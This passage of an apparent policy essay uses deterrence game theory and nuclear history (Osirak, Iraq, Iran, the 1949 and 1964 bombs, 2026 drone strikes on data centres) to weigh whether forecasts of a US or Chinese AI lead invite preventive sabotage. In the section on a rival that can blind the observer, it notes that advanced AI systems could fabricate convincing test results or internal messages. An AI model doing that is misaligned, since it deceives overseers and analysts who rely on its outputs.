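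This matters for AI because China and the United States each already know that the other is developing it, but not how far the other has got. Bas and Coe stress the same uncertainty in their nuclear cases. Debs and Monteiro ask whether the rival has begun, which is still an open question for narrower steps, such as an intelligence recursion.

Vague forecasts may help to keep the peace when nobody chooses the shift in power. *Peaceful Uncertainty* notes that standard models of the commitment problem assume states know how power will shift. If states must instead estimate the shift from past and present capabilities, the commitment problem can still lead to war, but less often than those models predict. This differs from Debs and Monteiro's result because the rival's options differ. A rival that can stop may do so when it sees that others are watching, but if nobody can stop the shift, a better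 forecast mainly helps the declining state decide when to fight.

### How good does the intelligence have to be?

Jelnov and colleagues add false alarms and inspections. Their builder decides in secret whether to make a bomb. If it has not made one, it can prove this by opening its facilities. Some builders lose little by opening up, but others would rather suffer an attack, for instance because they would lose face at home or look weak to their neighbours. The observer doesn't know which kind of builder it faces. If the facilities stay closed, it receives an intelligence report, and both sides know how often such reports are right. The observer then decides whether to attack, and an attack always destroys any bomb the builder has made.

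In their worked example, the builder values an unmolested bomb at 1, peace without a bomb at 0.15, an attack when it has no bomb at 0.1, and the loss of a bomb to an attack at 0. The observer values peace without a bomb at 1, destroying a real bomb at 0.7, a mistaken attack at 0.2 and leaving a bomb in place at 0. Jelnov and colleagues work out the case in which intelligence is right 80 per cent of the time. Applying their formulas to other levels of accuracy gives these results for a builder that keeps its facilities closed:

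| Accuracy of intelligence | Builder makes a bomb | Observer attacks | Observer attacks if there is no bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 63% | 87% | 84% |
| 80% | 82% | 81% | 50% |
| 90% | 11% | 18% | 9% |
| 99% | 1% | 2% | 1% |

The sudden change comes at an accuracy of about 86 per cent. (The paper states 82 per cent, but its formula gives the higher figure.) Below that level, the builder has a good chance of escaping notice and usually makes the bomb. The observer knows this, so it attacks after every warning and after some all-clears. At 80 per cent accuracy, an all-clear still leaves a 53 per cent chance that there is a bomb. When there is no bomb and the intelligence correctly reports none, the observer still attacks 37.5 per cent of the time.

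When the observer's intelligence is right more than 86 per cent of the time, the builder seldom risks building a bomb. The observer never attacks after an all-clear, and it sometimes holds back even after a warning, because bombs are then so rare that it suspects the warning is wrong. Even when the intelligence is right 99 per cent of the time, a warning means only a 53 per cent chance of a bomb.

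In the earlier model, the rival's behaviour was fixed, so the calm government started to attack once its forecasts were good enough to act on. In this model, every improvement in accuracy makes an attack less likely. However, as accuracy rises from 60 to 80 per cent, the builder becomes more likely to make a bomb. The observer attacks after every warning in any case, but it trusts all-clears more as its intelligence improves, so a builder that escapes notice is safer.

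The builder also gains when the observer has better intelligence, because it suffers fewer attacks. Jelnov and colleagues conclude that the builder might even want to leak information about itself. But good intelligence can also make formal inspections less attractive to the builder. In the example, if opening its facilities lowered its payoff by 0.015, the builder would open them when the observer's intelligence was right 80 per cent of the time. It would refuse at 90 per cent, because foreign spies would clear it most of the time anyway. A state that spies well on its rival's AI laboratories might therefore find the rival less willing to admit inspectors.

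A rival may have other reasons to refuse inspections. In a companion paper, *Confronting an Enemy with Unknown Preferences* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2018), the builder may keep its facilities closed to deter an attack by seeming armed. If it has no bomb, it may even want to provoke an attack that would win it support at home and abroad. AI companies have a more ordinary reason to refuse, because inspectors could carry away trade secrets. Their refusal would therefore be weak evidence of a secret bid for dominance, although a frightened rival might not see it that way.

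### What happens if the rival can blind the observer?

*Deterrence games and the disruption of information* (Ma, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2024) studies a rival that may be able to tamper with the intelligence, which the builder in the games above cannot do. One player threatens to punish another for a hidden hostile move, such as building a bomb or hacking a computer, and relies on a noisy signal to tell whether the move has happened. Some rivals can disrupt the signal, which turns it into pure noise. Only the rival knows whether it has this ability.

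As in the earlier paper, more accurate intelligence makes punishment less likely and leaves both players better off. A rival does better if it can disrupt the observer's signal. But as the observer becomes more convinced that its rival may have this ability, the observer grows more aggressive. The rival then behaves more cautiously, yet everyone ends up worse off, including rivals that can disrupt the signal.

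Suppose an intelligence service is right 90 per cent of the time when nobody interferes, and there is a 30 per cent chance that the rival can turn the service's reports into noise. Noise is right half the time, so the observer should expect the reports to be right only 78 per cent of the time. In the example from Jelnov and colleagues, that would be enough to move the observer from the cautious range to the aggressive one, even if the rival had never interfered.

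Each state would therefore like to be able to deceive foreign analysts while convincing them that it can't. AI makes analysts harder to convince, because a developer good enough to alarm a rival probably also has systems that could fabricate convincing test results or internal messages. Even a state with no plans to deceive anyone would have trouble proving it, since Chinese analysts who stole an American laboratory's records, for example, might reasonably wonder whether someone had planted them.

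### When does knowing a rival's capability make racers careless?

Besides the danger of an attack, a race carries the danger that a state in a hurry will neglect safety and cause an accident. Emery-Xu and colleagues study this second danger in a model without attacks. Two states compete to build a powerful technology, and each divides its effort between safety and performance. The winner then uses the technology, which may succeed or may cause a disaster that harms both states equally.

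Each state has a research capability x and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that the technology will work without a disaster if that state wins. Safety slows it down, so its performance is k = x − s. The chance that state 1 wins is

e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

where m measures how decisive a lead is. If a state's performance is half a unit better than its rival's, it wins 62 per cent of the time when m = 1 and over 99 per cent of the time when m = 10. In a decisive race, therefore, a small sacrifice of safety can buy a large improvement in the odds.

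Information about a rival's capability can make a race safer or more dangerous, because two states compete less if they learn that they are far apart but cut corners to get ahead if they learn that they are close. Suppose m = 5 and each state regards its rival's victory as no better than a disaster. Two states that know they are equally capable will each choose a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60 per cent chance of disaster. If one state leads by one unit in capability, it chooses a safety level of about 0.98 and the laggard chooses about 0.25. The leader usually wins, so the overall chance of disaster falls to about 17 per cent.

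Emery-Xu and colleagues compare races in which both states' capabilities are public with races in which each state knows only its own. On average, public information makes the race safer unless m is high. They also find that a race is more dangerous when the loser can also cause a disaster, because each state's own caution then protects it less. The loser of an AI race seems likely to have that ability, because a developer that comes second will probably still use what it has built.

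The same forecast can thus reduce the risk of an accident and increase the risk of an attack. In this model, news that the United States is far ahead of China would make the race less intense, because China would have little hope of winning and the United States could be careful without losing. But the same lead might tempt China into sabotage. News of a close race would make sabotage less urgent but encourage both countries to skip safety tests. A government that looked at only one of these dangers could easily misjudge whether a forecast had made it safer.

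### How well do these models fit AI?

In the nuclear models, a government that feels threatened can stop building. But private companies develop most advanced AI, so a threat against the United States restrains an American company only if the US government can and will restrain it. The company also weighs its own profits and losses, while an attack could harm the rest of the country far more than it harms the company. The government may not know exactly what the company's researchers are doing, so it could give an honest assurance that is wrong. Companies reveal more by selling their models than a bomb builder would, though they reveal much less about work in progress than about the models they sell.

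The nuclear models also assume that a state without a bomb can prove that it has none. AI laboratories cannot offer comparable proof, because commercial and military work look similar. A model that a company trains to find bugs in its customers' software might also find weaknesses in a foreign army's networks. Inspectors could agree on every fact about such a model and still disagree about whether it was dangerous. Better access would therefore help less than it does with nuclear facilities, and the judgment that matters, whether the rival has taken a forbidden step, could remain unreliable.

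A further difference is how much the rival gives up by stopping. In the model by Jelnov and colleagues, let w be the value to the builder of peace without the bomb and r its value of being attacked when it has no bomb, both on a scale where keeping the bomb is worth 1. The observer becomes cautious when its accuracy exceeds

(1 − r) / (1 − r + w)

If stopping meant giving up most of the economic benefits of AI, w might be only 0.05 and r 0.02, and the intelligence would have to be right more than 95 per cent of the time. If the rival could keep its ordinary AI industry, w might be 0.5 and r 0.3, and 58 per cent would be enough. This is a good argument for Hendrycks and Khoja's narrow red line around recursion. But a recursion is harder to detect than a large AI industry, so a narrower line could lower both the accuracy that deterrence needs and the accuracy that spies can achieve.

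Jelnov and colleagues assume that an attack destroys the bomb for good, and in the models by Bas and Coe and by Debs and Monteiro, the outcome of a war or a single attempt is final. Sabotage of an AI project would more likely delay it. Bas and Coe argue that states would launch limited attacks for the same reasons as full wars, though they might have to repeat the attacks. If the builder expects only a delay, the threat of an attack will restrain it less, even when the observer sees everything.

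China and the United States each build AI and watch the other do so. In the games with a hidden choice, one side builds while the other watches, and the builder never strikes back. If each country could attack the other's project, a state that opened its laboratories to show restraint would also show its rival where to strike. Greater visibility would still discourage secret building, but it could endanger whichever state opened up first.

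Bas and Coe's model probably describes ordinary AI progress better, since neither government seems likely to halt its whole AI industry under threat. The models with a hidden choice are more useful for specific steps that a government could forbid and police, such as starting a recursion. The hopeful finding about accurate intelligence therefore applies to a fairly small part of AI development, though perhaps the most dangerous one.

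### Can a forecast defeat or fulfil itself?

Suppose Chinese analysts forecast that the United States will gain a decisive lead within two years, and American officials learn of the forecast. If they slow down to avoid an attack, the lead does not arrive, and the forecast looks wrong because officials reacted to it. This always happens in Debs and Monteiro's game with perfect visibility, where the weaker state never builds because it would certainly be detected and attacked if it did.

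Self-defeating forecasts make it hard to judge the people who produce them. Suppose analysts issue 100 warnings that a rival will take the lead, and 80 would come true if nothing changed. If the rival slows down in half of those 80 cases, only 40 warnings come true. A government that looked only at outcomes would conclude that its analysts were right 40 per cent of the time, although they had judged the rival's original course correctly in 80 per cent of cases. It might ignore the next warning, and a rival that noticed would have less reason to slow down. Sabotage creates a similar problem, because an attacker that stops a project may never learn whether it would have given the rival a decisive lead. Analysts can reduce the problem by stating what they assume the rival will do, so that others can later check the assumption separately from the forecast.

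A forecast can also fulfil itself. If China believes a forecast of an early American lead, American officials may expect it to attack before the lead arrives and rush to get there sooner, which makes the forecast more accurate. Suppose the United States has a 20 per cent chance of a decisive lead at its normal pace and a 60 per cent chance if it rushes, and China will attack if it puts the chance above 40 per cent. If the Americans expect no attack, they keep to their normal pace and China has no reason to attack, but if they expect one, they rush and give China a reason. Both outcomes are stable, and since each government is already right about the other, a more accurate forecast would not get them out of the second.

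Bas and Coe find a similar effect over a longer period. In their model, states are more likely to fight now when they think a later war is likely, so two states may fight before either has the weapon because both expect war once one of them gets it. Burdette and Demelash think a state is more likely to fight to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. If both governments shared this view, they would have a reason to attack before AGI arrived.

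Hiding research or securing it better can also set off this spiral. A rival that moves its research to a secret site makes the other side's forecasts less accurate, and the other side may then attack on suspicion. Stronger security eventually makes an attack less attractive because sabotage is less likely to succeed. But security takes time to build, and a government that sees it going up may attack before the work is finished.

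A rival's decision to slow down or hurry probably depends on how close it is to finishing. In the earlier example of breakout time, a government needed five months to respond to a secret advance. A rival that could finish in three months might gamble on finishing before the government could respond. A rival that was 18 months away could not finish before an attack, so it would have more reason to negotiate, slow down or hide. The rival's reaction is therefore more likely to make an early forecast wrong and a late one right. But the rival has to guess how quickly its opponent can act, and if it underestimates that speed, it may hurry and still be attacked before it finishes.

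## What happened when states forecast a rival's nuclear bomb?

Governments have been predicting one another's nuclear weapons since the 1940s, and the records of what they expected, considered and did are the closest thing to a test of these models. Studying only the attacks would be misleading, because many governments expected a rival's bomb, considered attacking and held back. The best-documented examples are American. The table lists what US intelligence analysts predicted about the first Soviet and Chinese bombs.

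| Country and date of first test | Date of estimate | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 29 August 1949 | October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| | December 1947 | Doubtful before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 |
| | July 1948 | Most probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |
| | 24 August 1949 | No change |
| China, 16 October 1964 | December 1960 | Most probably 1963 |
| | April 1962 | Probably after 1963, perhaps by several years |
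| | July 1963 | Early 1964 at the soonest, more likely later in 1964 or in 1965 |
| | 26 August 1964 | After the end of 1964 |
| | 15 October 1964 | Possible at any time, likely within six to eight months |

### The Soviet bomb, 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb nearly four years before the date American analysts thought most probable. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) finds that their forecasts became more precise but less accurate over time. In their July 1948 forecast, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, the analysts considered a Soviet bomb only remotely possible even by mid-1950.

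In forecasting the Soviet bomb, Western analysts underestimated the Soviet Union's uranium supply, which they believed they could measure. The United States had a near-monopoly of high-grade ore, while Soviet ore often contained as little as 1 or 2 per cent uranium. Prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had too little uranium for a large programme. But by 1946 Soviet miners were working usable deposits in the Urals that Western analysts did not know about.

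The analysts knew that a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was producing 30 tons of very pure calcium a month for the Soviet Union, while the United States made only 3 to 5 tons a year. The only use for so much calcium of that purity was to extract uranium metal, and there was enough to produce perhaps 60 tons of metal a month. In June 1947 the analysts concluded that this much metal meant two large reactors. But they reasoned that the known ore could not support such a project, so it must be going badly. They also based their timetable on the American wartime programme, which made too little allowance for what the Soviets had learned from spies, from German scientists and from the fact that a bomb was possible.

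The United States was the only country with the bomb throughout these years, and it let this monopoly lapse without attacking. That fits poorly with Burdette and Demelash's view that a monopolist is more likely to attack. The historian Gian Gentile describes how the idea of preventive war spread among American planners after 1945, although leaders tended to speak of it cryptically because it went against the belief that Americans never strike first. When the navy secretary called openly for a war to secure peace in August 1950, the government disowned him.

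The bad forecast may have helped to keep the peace, since a government that expected a Soviet bomb in 1953 had no reason to rush into an attack in 1949. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because some prominent Americans kept calling for preventive strikes in the 1950s, when everyone knew about the Soviet bomb, and no president ordered one. CIA analysts also believed that Soviet leaders were unlikely to attack the West, however menacing their behaviour looked. Steury notes that later research has supported this judgement. It was probably more valuable than the analysts' mistaken forecast of when the Soviet Union would get the bomb.

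### The Chinese bomb, 1964

President Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test might be the worst event of the 1960s. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson 2000) uses declassified documents to show how far his government went in looking for ways to prevent it. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed sabotage, a naval blockade, conventional air attacks and a tactical nuclear strike as options. General LeMay, then their acting chairman, called overt force unrealistic. In July Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether Khrushchev would act against China or accept American action, but Khrushchev wasn't interested. In September Kennedy and Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, discussed flying in 300 to 500 commandos for a raid, and Kennedy wondered whether the Chinese would shoot down the planes.

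In 1963 Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, made the first detailed study of what a Chinese bomb would change. He concluded that it would not alter the balance of power in Asia for the foreseeable future. China would have to stay cautious, he reasoned, because American nuclear forces could reach it and it could not strike back at the United States. In April 1964 he assessed the case for an attack, which he thought would delay the Chinese program by perhaps four or five years. China would probably then rebuild underground. He also warned that China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases, that much of the world would blame the United States, and that the Americans might not know where all the targets were.

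American analysts had a fairly good idea of when China would have its first bomb, but they were wrong about where the material for it was being made. They assumed that China would use plutonium, as every other nuclear power had for its first bomb, and they mistakenly believed that a plant at Baotou contained a plutonium reactor. China was using enriched uranium from Lanzhou, a plant that the Americans thought was behind schedule but that had produced its first suitable uranium by mid-January 1964. Johnson thought a sabotage team might be able to destroy Baotou, but a raid there that summer would have left the material for the first bomb untouched.

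By September 1964 a Chinese test looked close, but American officials disagreed about how close. Satellite photographs showed a tower at the test site. The formal estimate of 26 August still put the test after the end of the year, because analysts thought China did not yet have enough plutonium. But in mid-September the director of central intelligence told NATO that China would test within 60 days. On 15 September President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let the test happen than take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action", and Johnson approved their recommendation the same day. They still hoped for a joint approach with Moscow, but the Soviet ambassador showed no interest. China exploded its bomb a month after Johnson's decision.

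Although officials disagreed about the month, few doubted that a Chinese bomb was coming. In the earlier model's terms, q was high, but the government still waited because it no longer thought the loss L was so large and it expected an attack to have serious consequences. President Johnson was also running for re-election as the candidate of peace and wanted to keep China out of the war in Vietnam, so it is hard to say how much the State Department's analysis mattered. The analysis also had critics, including George Rathjens, an arms control official, who objected that losing two or three of its largest cities would hurt the United States far more than a similar loss would hurt China. But China did not become more aggressive, and Burr and Richelson conclude that the analysts who expected caution predicted its behavior far more accurately than Kennedy had.

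### How often do states attack?

Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* surveys attacks on nuclear facilities from 1941 to about 2012, and cases where governments seriously considered one. It contains seven pairs of attacker and target, each counted once however often they clashed, and ten pairs in which one government considered attacking but did not. These counts leave out Iran's dispute with Israel and the United States, which was still unresolved. Most of the attacks were part of a war or of the long confrontation with Iraq after 1991. The only two exceptions were Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. The real number of rejected plans must be higher, because governments rarely publish them.

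Several of the governments that held back had good reason to believe their rival was making progress. India considered destroying Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in 1982, 1984 and 1986–87, and Indira Gandhi approved a raid before calling it off at the last minute. Indian officials feared international condemnation, among other things. In 1994 the United States came close to bombing North Korea's reactor. William Perry, the defence secretary, later wrote that the government had been prepared to risk war. Officials expected very heavy military losses, and a diplomatic agreement ended the crisis. The agreement delayed the danger, but the fear was well founded, as North Korea tested a bomb 12 years later.

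Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, tested statistically why states attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear programmes between 1941 and 2000. States were more likely to do so if they had fought the programme's owner before, if the owner was highly autocratic or if the two had conflicting foreign policies. The estimated effect of past violent conflict is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006, and other researchers have reproduced this figure from the original data. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the effect is clearly positive but its size is uncertain.

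Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that neither the prospect of retaliation nor the fear of condemnation deters states from attacking. This seems to contradict the American and Indian decisions, perhaps partly because they counted planned attacks together with actual ones. A frightened government starts making plans whatever the risks, and those risks may matter most when a leader has to give the order.

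All three predictors concern how much a government fears its rival, and none concerns when the rival is expected to finish a bomb. But in Bas and Coe's theory, the rival's estimated time to completion matters most. The predictors and the theory are compatible if hostility determines which programmes a state considers attacking and the expected completion date helps determine when.

If the same pattern held for AI, the United States would be more likely to attack than China. The two countries fought in Korea, and China is an autocracy. Every attack in Fuhrmann's survey on a state without nuclear weapons had a non-democratic target. The debate about MAIM usually assumes China would be the saboteur because it is behind. The nuclear record contains too few cases to settle the point, but it gives Chinese officials some reason to worry that an American government would attack if China took the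 lead.

### Osirak, 1981

Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor on 7 June 1981. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said afterwards that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built three, four or five bombs. The political scientist Dan Reiter later disputed how close that danger was. Hot Air's *The Osirak attack backfired and so will an attack on Iran* (2012) summarises his argument that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and that even if Iraq had escaped detection, it would have needed several years, perhaps until well into the 1990s, to make enough for one bomb. French technicians worked at the site, and international inspectors visited regularly.

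Before Israel attacked in 1981, it had already tried diplomacy, sabotage and assassination, according to HuffPost. *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* adds that the air force was planning the raid while the diplomats were still at work. Even if the bomb was far off, the reactor's start-up set a deadline for the attack. The Israeli government said that the reactor would start operating within months, and that bombing it after that would spread radioactive material over Baghdad. American planners had worried about the same problem in 1963, when they tried to send a spy plane with an infrared camera over Baotou to see whether the supposed reactor was running. In both cases, the important date was the last one on which an attack was feasible, which can fall years before the weapon is ready.

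The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian and destroyed the reactor. Whether it delayed an Iraqi bomb is still in dispute. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which draws on Iraqi sources, finds that the attack forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route but also provoked Saddam Hussein into starting a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. Ten years later, despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb, so by acting on its forecast, Israel had helped make it partly true.

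Iraq never got a bomb, as defenders of the raid can point out, but the 1991 war and the inspections that followed were much of the reason. Even the war was less thorough than it seemed. Many American bombs missed, and Fuhrmann notes that some nuclear sites survived partly because the United States did not know they existed. The secrecy of Iraq's programme had made the next attack harder, as Robert Johnson had expected secrecy to do in China's case.

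Israel's raid on the Syrian reactor at al-Kibar in 2007 went better. President George W. Bush had thought bombing it would be easy, but he refused because he feared the reaction to an unannounced attack on a sovereign country. Israel went ahead, and few governments complained. Syria bulldozed the ruins and has never tested a bomb.

In Fuhrmann's account, Iraq and Syria each depended on one main facility and neither was close to a weapon. Bombing probably works best at this early stage, when evidence about the state's intentions is also weakest. If a government waits for a reliable forecast, its rival may have spread the work over many sites by then.

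### Iraq, 2003

American analysts underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 war, and inspectors found much more than they expected afterwards. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies made the opposite mistake. They judged that Iraq was rebuilding its programme and would probably have a bomb before the end of the decade. They expected Iraq to need until 2007 to 2009 if it could not get bomb material from abroad. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed, saying the evidence did not show that Iraq had revived its programme.

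The bureau was right. After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it. Saddam Hussein had stayed vague about his weapons partly to deter Iran. The builder in Jelnov and colleagues' second paper similarly keeps his facilities closed to seem armed.

Washington had a better forecast available before it invaded Iraq. Inspectors had returned to the country in November 2002, and on 7 March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) told the UN Security Council that they had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The United States invaded within two weeks. Its government also feared chemical and biological weapons and wanted to remove Saddam Hussein, so the nuclear forecast was only one of its reasons for war. But even the US intelligence agencies' own forecast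 left at least four years for inspections if Iraq could not buy the material for a bomb. The decision fits a very low threshold for attack, at which reassuring inspection results make no difference, much better than it fits a fear that time to act was running out.

### Iran, from Stuxnet to 2026

Israel warned of an Iranian bomb for decades before it openly attacked Iran's nuclear program in 2025. In 2012 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that nobody could wait much longer. American intelligence agencies were less alarmed. In 2007 they concluded that Iran had stopped designing nuclear weapons in 2003, and that it would probably be able to make enough enriched uranium for a bomb between 2010 and 2015. In March 2025 they still judged that Iran was not building a bomb.

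Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, became public in 2010 after it had wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges. Iran replaced the machines and went on to enrich more uranium than before. The operation had few consequences for the attackers, and Iran did not go to war over it, which supports the view that governments will use covert sabotage more readily than bombing. It also suggests that sabotage on this scale may delay a program by only months. A negotiated agreement in 2015 limited Iranian enrichment until the United States withdrew from it in 2018.

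Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and military leadership on 13 June 2025, and American bombers joined in nine days later. By then Iran had enough highly enriched uranium for about nine bombs if it enriched the material further, which shortened the time it would have needed to build one. But Israel and the United States did not agree that Iran had decided to build a weapon, so a shared forecast cannot explain the attack. The feasibility of an attack had changed more than the forecast. Messmer (2024) had already observed in *Why Israel should be wary of a strike on Iran’s nuclear programme* that Israel might have the upper hand after exchanging attacks with Iran that autumn. Israel had weakened Iran's air defences and its ally Hezbollah, and the United States could supply bombs heavy enough for the buried plant at Fordow, so in the model's terms c had fallen and s had risen.

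An early American assessment estimated that the attack had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by a few months, while the Pentagon later said up to two years. The attack damaged the programme but also made the next forecast harder, because Iran suspended its cooperation with IAEA inspectors, who could then no longer account for its enriched uranium. *Israel's preemptive war could finally push Iran to go nuclear* (2025) predicted that the attack might make an Iranian bomb inevitable. Messmer had used Osirak to warn of a similar miscalculation.

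The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again at the end of February 2026, less than nine months after their first attack. They may have had other aims, but their return so soon suggests that they did not believe the first attack had solved the nuclear problem. It is too early to tell whether the second will drive Iran towards a bomb or away from it. Either way, a state that relies on preventive attacks to delay a programme should expect to repeat them.

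### Where does the comparison with AI fail?

A nuclear weapon cannot be built without plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Analysts who count a rival's material correctly can therefore put an upper limit on its arsenal, although the Soviet case shows that they can miscount badly. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, but a chip count sets a much looser limit because AI capability also depends on algorithms.

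A first nuclear test is also unmistakable. In 1964 eleven American stations detected the electromagnetic pulse from the Chinese explosion, and within four days scientists learned from the debris that the bomb used uranium. Analysts could then see exactly how they had been wrong. AI has no comparable event, so a government that misjudged a rival's lead might never find out and could make the same mistake again.

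Most of the states attacked had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Some Americans wanted to strike the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and Moscow considered bombing China's nuclear facilities in 1969, but neither attack took place. The exception in Fuhrmann's survey is Iraq's 1991 missile attack on Israel's Dimona reactor, which missed and came when Iraq was already under heavy bombardment. This record suggests that the United States and China are less likely to openly attack each other's AI projects than the attacks on Iraq or Iran would imply.

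Other differences suggest more danger. Kennedy once mused about sending "an anonymous airplane" to destroy China's nuclear plants, but no such airplane existed. A cyberattack on an AI laboratory might come close to what he had in mind. Governments have used covert means more often than a list of air raids shows. Inkstick's *The long history of assassinating nuclear scientists* reports that at least four countries have captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists in nine national weapons programmes.

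The stakes could also be higher with AI. Robert Johnson could argue that a few Chinese bombs would not matter much because the United States had vastly more. A government that expected its rival to gain a decisive lead in AI could not make that argument. The American decision of 1964 therefore supports restraint only if analysts can show that the rival's lead would be tolerable, and that part of the AI forecast has the least evidence behind it.

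### Data centres as military targets

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel opened their war on Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, confirmed the damage. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* cites the Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, as saying that these were the first confirmed military attacks on a large commercial cloud provider.

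Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026) initially reported that it was unclear whether Iran had aimed at the buildings. Iran's Revolutionary Guards then said they had targeted the Bahrain site because it ran computing work for the US military. AWS declined to comment, and an Air Force contractor said classified work stays in facilities in the United States. Nothing in these accounts suggests that Iran wanted to slow anyone's AI development. The attacks were also retaliation in an ongoing war, so they provide little evidence about whether a state would bomb data centres in peacetime.

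The Iranian drone strikes on AWS facilities are better evidence of how much damage such attacks can do. AWS divides each region into separate zones so that the region can survive the loss of one, but the drones disabled two of the three in the Emirates. The fires and the water used to fight them both caused damage. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reported in September that some customers in both countries had lost data permanently. According to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a site in Abu Dhabi and another in Bahrain were still mostly offline more than six months after the strikes.

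Delaney's argument about MAIM requires a delay of six months, but putting a building out of use for six months does not necessarily stop an AI project for that long. AWS told customers to move their work to other regions, and a developer with spare chips elsewhere could do the same. A company with most of its chips in one place would have more trouble. AI data centres tend to be much larger than the sites Iran hit, which makes them easier targets, and each gigawatt of capacity costs at least $50 billion.

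The war has affected where companies are willing to build. OpenAI had agreed to be the first tenant of a huge complex in the Emirates, but by September it had not signed a lease. Officials there have suggested putting data centres underground and surrounding them with defences against drones. Burying the centres would make them harder to monitor by satellite and harder to destroy, as it did with Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow.

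## Should forecasts be kept secret, shared with the rival or published?

Advisers who expect AI to become enormously powerful have to decide whether to tell political leaders. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, calls this choice a trap. He writes that most people would think it crazy not to tell them, but he doubts that this settles the matter. Burdette and Demelash's study for RAND found that a preventive attack is most likely when leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first mover's advantage to last. An adviser who convinces a president of all this may make war more likely. The alternative is to say little and hope that powerful AI turns out to be stabilising.

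### Should advisers keep leaders in the dark?

The argument for saying little is strongest when an adviser would be describing the harm from a rival's lead. In the earlier model, an attack means a loss of 20 for the government and works half the time. If leaders expect a loss of 40 from a rival's decisive lead, the attack threshold is 20/(0.5 × 40) = 1, so they will never attack. If a briefing persuades them that the loss would be 100, the threshold falls to 0.4. Leaders who already put the probability of the lead above 0.4 now have a reason to attack, even though they have learned nothing new about its likelihood.

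The same briefing could cover how little an attack would achieve. If sabotage would remove only a fifth of the expected loss, the threshold goes back up to 1. Leaders who have heard only about the power of AI are therefore more dangerous than leaders who have heard the whole argument, and some leaders already seem to have heard only the first part. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that President Trump told reporters in November 2026 that "whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's name for AI, short for "super intelligence". The companies that sell AI will tell leaders about its power whatever advisers do, so if careful advisers kept quiet, leaders would mostly miss the qualifications, such as that a lead may be short or that sabotage may only delay it.

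Alarm can also lead governments to talk. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that American officials went to Switzerland in 2024 to discuss the dangers of AI, but the Chinese delegation dismissed the idea of runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls. Trump's team showed little interest in continuing the talks, according to Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser. In spring 2026, the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments, and officials began to discuss an emergency channel.

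This is only one case, and the officials were reacting to an existing model, not a forecast. Mythos also threatened computer networks in both countries, whereas a forecast of an American lead would frighten China far more than the United States. Still, in 2024 one side did not believe in the danger, so it saw little to negotiate about. An adviser who keeps quiet also cannot control what the rival's advisers tell their leaders. On balance, the argument for informing leaders is stronger, provided the briefing includes the limits and harms of an attack.

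### What if only one government has the forecast?

If American analysts warn that China is a year away from a decisive lead and the government keeps the warning secret, the United States is less likely to be surprised by China's progress, but China is more likely to be surprised by sabotage or an attack. China does not know that it has become a target, so it has no reason to slow down or explain itself. Secrecy also means that few people can correct the analysts if they are wrong. American analysts wrongly believed for years that China had a plutonium reactor at Baotou, and they had little chance of checking this with the Chinese.

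Asking the rival about a warning before acting on it could prevent many mistaken attacks. In the earlier model, a calm government with an 80 per cent accurate forecast attacked in 32 of 100 situations, and 16 of those attacks followed false alarms. If it first asked its rival about each warning, and the rival could disprove six in ten false alarms by opening its records, it would launch about 22 attacks, about 6 of them mistaken. But a rival that was close to a decisive lead could use the time to protect its project or look for the spy who had exposed it.

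Secrecy also makes bargaining harder. If a government demands that its rival stop a project but won't show its evidence, the rival may suspect a bluff or an attempt to hold back a competitor. Sullivan said Chinese officials naturally treat any American proposal for limits as a trap.

Secrecy gives leaders more room to wait. Seven weeks before an election, President Johnson and his advisers decided in private to let China test its bomb. If voters had known what the advisers knew, Johnson would have had to defend his inaction against his opponent's attacks.

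### What changes when both governments have it?

A forecast shared by two governments helps only if each knows that the other has seen it. If American officials think China has not noticed an approaching American lead, they will see no need to reassure it. Chinese officials who have noticed may then conclude that the Americans don't want to reassure them.

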